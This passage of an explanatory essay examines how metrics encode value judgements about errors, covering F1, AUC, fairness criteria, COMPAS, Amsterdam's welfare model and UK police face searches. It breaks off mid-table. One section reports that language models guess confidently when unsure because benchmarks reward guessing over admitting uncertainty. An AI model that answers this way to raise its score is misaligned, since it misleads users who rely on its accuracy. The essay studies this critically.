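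European law also uses the word "accuracy", but in a broader sense. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain that the European Commission uses the word to mean how well a system performs its intended task. Providers have to list and justify the metrics they used, so they are free to report the consequences of different errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the coming technical standards will settle which errors matter most.

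F1 is a popular alternative when the condition is rare. It combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 ignores true negatives, so a system that flags nobody scores zero. System A scores 0.59 and system B 0.49. We can find the costs behind this ranking from the F1 fraction, whose denominator is the number of people flagged plus the number who are ill. Flagging one more patient adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so the implied threshold for *p* is half of F1.

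For system A, that is a threshold of 29%, which makes one miss count as much as 2.4 false alarms. For a poor system with an F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 10% and a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, while for a perfect system the threshold is 50% and a miss counts as much as one. A developer who tunes a system by F1 therefore gives missed patients less weight as the system improves, although the patients are just as ill.

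The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Flores and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Hand to show that, if the scores are calibrated, AUC averages regret over many thresholds, with weights that depend on how many people have scores near each threshold.

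Suppose one system gives most patients scores near 2% and another gives most of them scores near 8%. The first system's AUC depends heavily on how it performs when a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. The second system's AUC depends heavily on how it performs when a miss counts as much as 11.5. The clinic's patients and doctors are the same in both cases, so there is no reason to weigh a missed illness differently.

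AUC makes more sense when an organisation can act on only a limited number of cases. If the clinic has exactly 100 free appointments and always fills them, the system that gives more of them to ill patients has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms. It is better at every cost ratio, so the clinic can compare how many of the 100 patients each system selects are ill. AUC is a reasonable summary if the number of appointments varies unpredictably. The clinic still needs the cost ratio to decide how many appointments to offer.

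### When people dispute the ratio

A clinic might use a survey or a committee to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and someone will probably object to the number. In the example, the objection often won't change which system is better. If doctors say 10 and patients say 40, system B is better at both figures and every figure in between.

The dispute matters only if the range of estimates includes the crossover point. If the estimates run from 2 to 10, the clinic doesn't have to agree on an exact number. It only has to decide whether one missed patient is worse than 4.5 wasted appointments, which is a much easier question to put to a meeting. Estimates are likely to differ more where a flag can lead to an arrest, as in police face searches.

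Some metrics average over the possible ratios instead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an illness as 1 and its absence as 0. If the system gives an ill patient a 30% chance of being ill, the squared difference for that patient is 0.7², or 0.49. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score is equivalent to averaging regret evenly over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. A false alarm is worse than a miss at thresholds above 50%, which make up half of that range. Critics have complained that no doctor would consider much of the range plausible.

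Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and offer a version that averages only over a plausible range, for example thresholds from 5% to 20%. Narrowing the range can change which system ranks better. When both systems' settings are fixed, system A has less than half of system B's average regret over the full range, but system B has the lower average from 5% to 20%.

Limiting the range is a clear improvement, but the average still depends on how one weights the values within it. For the estimates from 2 to 10, counting all *ratios* equally gives the same result as using the middle ratio, 6, and favours system B. Expressed as *thresholds*, the same range runs from 33% down to 9.1%. Counting all thresholds equally gives the same result as using the middle one, about 21%, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.7 and favours system A. The choice of scale changes which system is favoured, even though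 the estimates of harm are the same. A KPI that averages over disputed estimates of harm can therefore hide a value judgement as easily as accuracy does, and the clinic would do better to publish the curves and the crossover point.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Assigning penalties to errors can also turn honesty into a metric. A language model can respond to a factual question with its best guess or with "I don't know." Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would score 30 points on average by guessing, and none by honestly answering "I don't know" each time.

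Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence level *t* and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is the clinic's threshold rule with answering in place of flagging. A wrong answer is the false positive, and withholding a right answer is the false negative. The penalty is 1 point at a confidence level of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. In the example above, guessing on all 100 questions would score −40 at the 50% level.

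*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that applies a penalty of this kind. It was developed at Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, and originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and a model gains by answering whenever its confidence is above 50%. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

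The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't give the right answer. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in October and November. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

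| Model | Company | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Rates can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on an older set of questions, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

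GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not show that most of its answers are wrong. The rate is also a poor KPI on its own, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The opposite can happen too. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, leads the same table with 79% right answers and a net score of 67. The difference means that it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong out of the 21 it fails to answer correctly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It guesses far more readily than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also knows much more. Which model is better depends on the penalty:

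| Model | Right answers per 100 | Wrong answers per 100 | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.5 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

These are estimates from rounded figures. Claude Fable 5.2 wins clearly at the benchmark's own penalty, the three models are almost level at a penalty of 3, and Gemini 4 Argon wins at 9. Someone preparing for a quiz should probably use Claude Fable 5.2, while a nurse checking a drug dose without a reference book has more reason to want Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison isn't quite fair to any of the models, since a model told about a penalty of 9 might decline more questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the confidence level.

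Artificial Analysis also combines this benchmark with others in an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. The current version gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Suppose a model declines every question it isn't sure of. If it knows half of the answers, one extra guess raises its expected index score only if it is more than 50% confident. If it knows four fifths of them, it needs to be more than about 71% confident. As with F1, the implied penalty for an error depends on how good the model is, which isn't obvious from the published weights.

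### When the same error hurts one person more

Total cost is open to the same objection as an average, because it adds up harm across people and usually treats every false positive as equally harmful. A wrongly suspended payment may be a nuisance to a claimant with savings but may cause one without savings to fall behind on the rent.

The rule can allow for this, because it doesn't require costs to be the same in every case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount. Elkan assumes that refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, that refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20, and that approving a genuine one earns it 2% of the amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%.

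The welfare office could do the same. Suppose a missed fraud does 10 units of harm, and a wrongful suspension does 1 unit to a claimant with savings and 5 to a claimant without. The office would then suspend payments when the chance of fraud is above 1 / 11, or 9%, for claimants with savings and 5 / 15, or 33%, for those without. If it used the average harm of 3 for everybody, the threshold would be 23%. It would then suspend a claimant without savings who had a 25% chance of fraud, although the expected harm of suspending is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and the expected harm of continuing the payment is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

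The thresholds depend heavily on the unit used to measure harm. Economists often measure a harm by what people would pay to avoid it. A claimant with savings might pay £500 to avoid a suspension, while one without might manage only £50. If a missed fraud costs £1,000, those figures produce thresholds of 33% for the richer claimant and 5% for the poorer one, even if the poorer claimant would suffer more and should therefore have the higher threshold. An office that weighs errors by the harm they cause should instead estimate what happens to people, for instance by recording missed rent payments after a suspension.

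Sometimes the office can reduce the harm an error does. If it kept paying claimants during an investigation, a false flag would do much less damage to those without savings, and the office could use a similar threshold for everyone without asking about their bank balance. A doctor can often tell a patient the probability and let the patient weigh the side effects. Flores and colleagues note that men differ in how they weigh the harms of prostate treatment, so one cost ratio for all would be wrong for many.

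This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even with a separate cost for each person, enough small savings can outweigh one family's four months without money. The office would still need a separate limit on suspended payments. With separate thresholds, honest claimants without savings would also be falsely flagged less often than honest claimants with savings, and more of the fraud among claimants without savings would go undetected. The office would have chosen these unequal error rates on purpose, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a fair system should make each kind of error equally often in every group.

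## The case for equal error rates across groups

Under the separate thresholds in the last example, an honest claimant with savings has only a weak complaint about her higher risk of being flagged, because a suspension does her less harm. Her complaint would be much stronger if false flags hurt everyone equally and the groups differed in ethnicity. Suppose the policy with the lowest total cost flags 15% of honest immigrants and 5% of honest citizens. An honest immigrant is then three times as likely to be flagged as an honest citizen, because other people with similar records committed fraud. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) write in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that innocent people in a group that gets higher risk scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

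Advocates of error-rate parity can accept that unequal rates sometimes lower the total cost. They argue that it is wrong for a public body to save money by concentrating its mistakes on the innocent members of one group, much as it would be wrong for a country to conscript soldiers only from the region where conscription is cheapest.

Error rates also matter in practice because they affect what people gain by behaving well, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out. Suppose a system flags 80% of fraudulent claimants in two groups, but 40% of honest claimants in the first group and 10% in the second. Staying honest lowers the risk of a flag by 40 percentage points in the first group and by 70 in the second. If some people respond to that difference, the system will contribute to a higher fraud rate in the first group.

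### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) turned the principle into two rules. Equal opportunity requires the false negative rate to be the same in every group, so that people who merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, are wrongly refused it equally often. Equalised odds also requires the false positive rate to be the same.

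| Rule | Fraud detection | Cancer screening |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Honest claimants in every group run the same risk of a flag | Patients with cancer in every group run the same risk of a missed diagnosis |
| Equalised odds | Fraudulent claimants in every group also have the same chance of escaping | Healthy patients in every group also run the same risk of a needless scan |

Neither rule requires the office to flag the same share of each group. An office that flagged every fraudulent claimant and nobody else would satisfy both, even if fraud was more common in one group.

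A developer can apply the rules to an existing score without retraining the system. Equal opportunity needs only a separate threshold for each group. Equalised odds is harder, because a group's threshold sets both of its error rates. If the score is more accurate for one group, the developer may have to make some of that group's decisions at random to match the other group's error rates. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because poor predictions about any group now worsen the decision maker's own results, which gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data.

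### Why the rules conflict with equally reliable flags

A caseworker who sees a flag will want it to mean the same thing whoever the claimant is. This requires the share of flags that are correct, or positive predictive value (PPV), to be equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this requirement conflicts with equal error rates.

Let *p* be the base rate of fraud among *N* claimants, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. The system catches *p*(1 − FNR)*N* fraudulent claimants. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so a PPV of 80% means one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* honest claimants gives

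FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the base rate alone determines the false positive rate. Here are two groups of 2,000 claimants, with a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 30% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Fraudulent claimants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 700 | 280 |
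| False flags | 175 | 70 |
| Honest claimants | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

An honest person in Group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest person in Group B. The office can remove this gap only by giving something else up. If it lets Group B's false positive rate rise to 17.5%, only half of the flags in Group B will be correct. If it instead cuts Group A's rate to 4.4% and keeps flags equally reliable in both groups, it will catch 17.5% of the fraud in Group A, down from 70%. Chouldechova suggests that letting the reliability of flags differ between groups may be the best choice in at least some cases.

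Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated, the average score in each group equals the group's base rate. Call the average score of honest people *x* and that of fraudulent people *y*. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If two groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect, then average scores will differ between the groups for innocent people or for guilty people, or the scores won't be calibrated. With unequal base rates, only a system that predicts perfectly, scoring every innocent person 0 and every guilty person 1, avoids all three problems. The same holds for human judges who estimate risk. Even roughly equal averages with calibrated scores require nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

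### The dispute over COMPAS

Both results came out of an argument about COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

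Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from the same data shows how both could be right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Among those who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping high-risk ratings equally reliable, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

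If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, this gap means that Black defendants who would never have reoffended serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false high-risk rating were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

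All these figures count only recorded reoffending. In 2015 American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" were probably people who reoffended without getting caught. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often, the true error rates could differ from those either side cited.

### The reply from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think the equal error rates should go. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody, set by the costs of each error. Under this policy, error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose every claimant has either a 40% or a 10% chance of having committed fraud, and the office flags anyone above 25%:

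| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants at 40% risk, all flagged | 600 | 200 |
| Claimants at 10% risk, none flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 360 | 120 |
| All honest claimants | 720 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 50% | 14% |

The office treats people with the same risk the same way. To equalise the false positive rates, it would have to ignore people in Group A whose risk is 40%, or flag people in Group B whose risk is 10%.

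Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, supposing that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime (a risk threshold of 25%). The best way to equalise the rates, under that assumption, was to detain white defendants with a risk above 17% and Black defendants with a risk above 31%. (One sentence in their paper reverses these figures, but the argument that follows requires this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it, and release Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%. Black neighbourhoods would suffer more crime as a result, because most victims of violence know their attacker.

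Under a parity target, harmful changes can also look like progress. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants, that group's false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when the estimates were barely better than chance. Now suppose police start arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts release them before trial. The number of innocent people in detention stays the same, but the number of innocent defendants rises, so the false positive rate falls even though the arrests have hurt the people the target is meant to protect.

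Advocates of parity have three answers. One is that a single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates are right. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups commit fraud, but investigators have checked everyone in the first group and only half of those in the second. Their records will show fraud rates of 10% and 5%, and a system trained on them will overstate the first group's relative risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records have this problem and see no easy solution, though they recommend predicting violent offences, for which they think arrests are less biased.

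Another answer is that errors may harm some groups more than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that separate thresholds could be justified if detaining Black defendants did more social harm than detaining other defendants. This is the cost rule from the previous section, which would equalize error rates only by coincidence.

The third answer is that the honest claimant's 40% risk reflects what the office knows about people with similar files, and better information might show that she is honest. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that good information doesn't remove the gap, since the Broward predictions were about as accurate for Black defendants (an AUC of 0.76) as for white ones (0.75). But neither figure is close to 1, where the gap would disappear, and an office that can't yet predict well is still choosing who is harmed by its lack of information.

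These answers justify checking the records and the consequences of errors when false positive rates differ between groups, but not a KPI that measures only the gap, because an office could meet that KPI by making worse predictions.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that developers often achieve parity by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it finds 90% of cases in white patients and 70% in Black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system finds 80% of their cases, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. It can then reach parity only by raising the threshold for white patients until the system finds just 80% of their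 cases too. The system would miss ten more of every 100 white patients with cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

Fairness software tends to equalize error rates partly by worsening results for the better-off group, because it looks for the most accurate system that satisfies the equality. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group to the level of the better-off one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in each case parity came partly from worse results for the better-off group. They also cite research on image recognition in which most methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group. These results would look like progress in a report that gave only the size of the gap.

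Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep parity measures as a warning that a system may be harming one group, but when choosing which system to use, they would set a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum of 80%, the hospital could use the system that finds 90% of cancers in white patients and 80% in the other group, and would have no reason to equalize the rates by missing more cancers in white patients.

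The objection is weaker when somebody has to bear the errors. If an office has staff for exactly 100 investigations, investigating fewer people in one group means investigating more in another, so equalizing error rates redistributes the harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody. One could still defend such losses by arguing that hospitals would repair a bad system sooner if it failed white patients as often as Black ones. That argument needs evidence that the repair follows, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers don't collect evidence of this kind. Until the repair was made, the hospital would be leaving people with undiagnosed cancer to create pressure for it.

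### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to equalise error rates across groups in its welfare system and gave outsiders unusual access to the results. Its Smart Check model scored benefit applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits. Applications that scored above a threshold went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age.

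Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of the first version on the same cases:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False flags as a share of people who merited no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
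| False flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and they rejected the fourth measure as too focused on the model's efficiency. The measure they chose resembles equal opportunity but divides by everyone in the group, not just those who merited no investigation. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones merited no investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 10% of each group, the false positive rates would have been about 19% and 25%, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have run a higher risk of being flagged even though the model met the city's standard.

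Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it on recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged applicants with a Western nationality more often.

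To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that didn't. This weakened the link between nationality and "worth investigating" that the model could learn. The gap by nationality almost disappeared in testing, but the difference between the nationality groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city hadn't checked.

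The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The table shows whom each process wrongly flagged more often, according to Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025):

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in testing | About equal | Men |
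| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than the caseworkers at identifying applications that merited one. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

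Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' account.

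Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project team wanted another 12 months, but couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, and he thought the apparent bias would be very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to the caseworkers, whom its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. A fair test would have held the model and the caseworkers to the same standard.

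Some critics wouldn't have accepted the model even with equal error rates. In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates advised the city to drop the project. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalizing error rates wouldn't address this objection, because it only changes how false accusations are distributed across groups.

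### When metrics disagree about one model

Smart Check's first version was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three measures and against Dutch applicants by a fourth. Researchers have tried to measure how common such disagreements are, with mixed success. Alsayed proposes an index that is zero when all metrics agree. In a face-recognition test that grouped people by the first letter of their names, the index was about 1.1 for one model and 1.0 for another, which he considers substantial disagreement.

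But in the group figures he publishes, the four groups rank in the same order on accuracy, false positives and false negatives, with A–F best and S–Z worst. Taken literally, his formula ranks each metric from low to high, so it counts a group with high accuracy and few errors as a disagreement. This gives an index of about 0.91 for those figures. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate, so that a high number is bad on every metric, lowers the index to about 0.02. His study is therefore weak evidence that fairness metrics usually conflict. The Amsterdam figures are much better evidence, because the disagreement there follows from different base rates.

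Grazioso and colleagues study a different source of conflict, which arises when a decision has more than two possible results. Auditors often reduce these to yes or no by merging all but one. Suppose a welfare office can approve a claim, ask for a missing document or send an investigator. Among people who only need to supply a document, the system makes the wrong decision for 20% in each of two groups. It immediately approves all the wrongly handled claims in one group and sends investigators for all of them in the other. An auditor who checks only whether the system correctly requested a document would find identical error rates.

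These choices can matter in court. Grazioso and colleagues explain that under EU law a statistical gap can shift the burden of proof to the organisation, though it doesn't prove discrimination. A non-Dutch applicant suing over a model like Smart Check's first version could point to a false positive rate of 44% for non-Dutch applicants against 26% for Dutch ones. The city could answer that a smaller share of its flags were wrong for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and a judge would have to decide which comparison matters.

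## A case where the views give different answers: face searches on the UK Police National Database

Amsterdam's officials tried to even out their model's errors by changing its training data. British police had a simpler option for their national face-search system: raising one threshold removes most of its false matches and most of the bias in them. They raised it in 2024 but reversed the decision a month later. Whether the reversal was a mistake depends on how one weighs the errors and on some unpublished facts.

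The Police National Database brings together intelligence from forces across the UK. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can compare it with about 19 million police photographs of people taken in custody. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it happens after the event, whereas live facial recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist.

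The software, made by Cognitec, scores how similar each custody photograph is to the suspect's picture and lists the highest-scoring candidates above the threshold. A search is a miss if the suspect is in the database but isn't listed, and a false positive if the suspect isn't in the database but the software lists anyone. The miss rate and the false positive rate are therefore proportions of searches rather than of people.

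### The laboratory's test

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches where the roughly 180,000 reference images included another photograph of the volunteer, and 3,914 where they did not. Nearly all the reference images were real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men).

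With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But a system with no threshold also returns candidates for everyone who isn't in the database, so police need to know what happens when they set one:

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hits, all subjects** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| **False positives, all subjects** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
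| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for white subjects as a whole was 0.04%. A report by ethnicity alone would give 5.5% for Black subjects, which doesn't match the rate for either Black men or Black women. The rate also varied by age. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

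The gap for Black women is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Only 60 Black women took part, so each face was used in about ten of the roughly 590 searches. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which puts their true false-positive rate between about 5% and 15%. The ratio of their rate to white women's is even less certain, because white women's 0.1% rate implies about one false positive in some 800 searches. A second false positive would have cut the ratio from roughly 100 to 50.

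The test also differs from real use in ways that could change the rates substantially. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, while a CCTV still may be blurred. The real database is about 100 times larger, so it offers far more chances of finding a lookalike. Its demographic mix is also different. If it resembles that of the people police arrest, the database has about six times as many images of Black women as the test did, but over 400 times as many of white men. False candidates usually come from the same group as the person in the picture, so white men's false positive rate could rise more than Black women's.

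### Two averages for the same system

The 2.7% average gives roughly equal weight to groups that police search for at very different rates. The laboratory's report includes arrest figures for 2020 to 2022, in which white men make up 69.2% of the total and Black women 1.0%. Weighting each group's false positive rate at 0.8 by its share of arrests gives

0.7% × 3.0 + 7.2% × 5.3 + 1.0% × 9.9 + 8.6% × 0.4 + 13.3% × 0.1 + 69.2% × 0.0 ≈ 0.55%

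for Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men in that order. This is a calculation from the published figures, and the laboratory did not report it. The average falls to a fifth of its former value, although the software, the threshold and every group's rate are the same. An official who wanted a KPI below 1% could get one by choosing these weights, and could defend them as more realistic.

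The National Physical Laboratory made a similar adjustment at a threshold of 0.7 to see whose photographs would come up as the top false candidate:

| | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

It concludes that whom police search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the totals, but Black women still appear at about nine times their share of arrests and white men at less than half of theirs, so the adjustment doesn't remove the bias.

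These candidates bear the harm of a wrong match, because they may become suspects. The unknown person in the CCTV picture loses nothing. Police once detained everyone in the database, but courts did not necessarily convict them. Some of the custody images are held unlawfully, and Computer Weekly reports official estimates of how many that range from "hundreds of thousands" to "probably several million".

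### How bad a false positive would have to be

Suppose police run 200 searches, and the suspect is in the database in half of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds 7.1 more suspects and adds 2.7 false positives. The change is worth making if a false positive is less than 7.1 / 2.7, or about 2.6, times as bad as a miss. (This is the reverse of the cost ratio in the clinic example, which counted false alarms per miss.) The same sum for each group gives very different answers:

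| Searches for | Extra hits per 100 searches with a true match | Extra false positives per 100 searches without one | Lower the threshold if a false positive is as bad as fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 7.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 misses |
| Black women | 9.3 | 9.9 | 0.94 misses |
| Black men | 15.9 | 0.4 | 40 misses |
| Asian women | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.77 misses |
| Asian men | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.11 misses |
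| White women | 6.5 | 0.1 | 65 misses |
| White men | 8.3 | 0.0 | No limit |

Someone who thinks that wrongly suggesting a suspect is as bad as missing one would choose a threshold of 0.8 for the whole population and 0.9 for Black women. The case for 0.8 is weakest for Asian men, whom public discussion of the test has mostly overlooked. At 0.9 the software already finds 99% of them, so a lower threshold adds false positives but almost no hits. With the arrest weights, the overall figure rises from 2.6 misses to about 15. All these figures are rough because error rates measured on small groups are imprecise. If the false positive rate for Black women is between 5% and 15%, their limit could be between about 0.6 and 1.9.

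The assumption that half of searches have a true match favours the lower threshold. If fewer suspects are in the database, lowering the threshold finds fewer extra matches, and more searches can return only false positives. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches in 2023–24, which led to 57 positive matches or leads, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. If only those 57 searches had a true match to find, a false positive would have to be less than a twenty-fifth as bad as a miss to justify a threshold of 0.8. The real share of searches with a true match is probably higher, because the software can miss people who are in the database when the picture is poor.

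The comparison between 0.9 and 0.8 also leaves out 0.85. Moving from 0.9 to 0.85 raises the hit rate by 5.5 points and the false positive rate by 0.2 points. Moving on to 0.8 raises the hit rate by only 1.6 more points and the false positive rate by another 2.5. If half of searches have a true match, 0.85 does the least harm overall whenever one false positive is as bad as about 0.6 to 28 misses. Most people's estimates would fall in that range.

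### Which threshold each view favours

| View | Preferred threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
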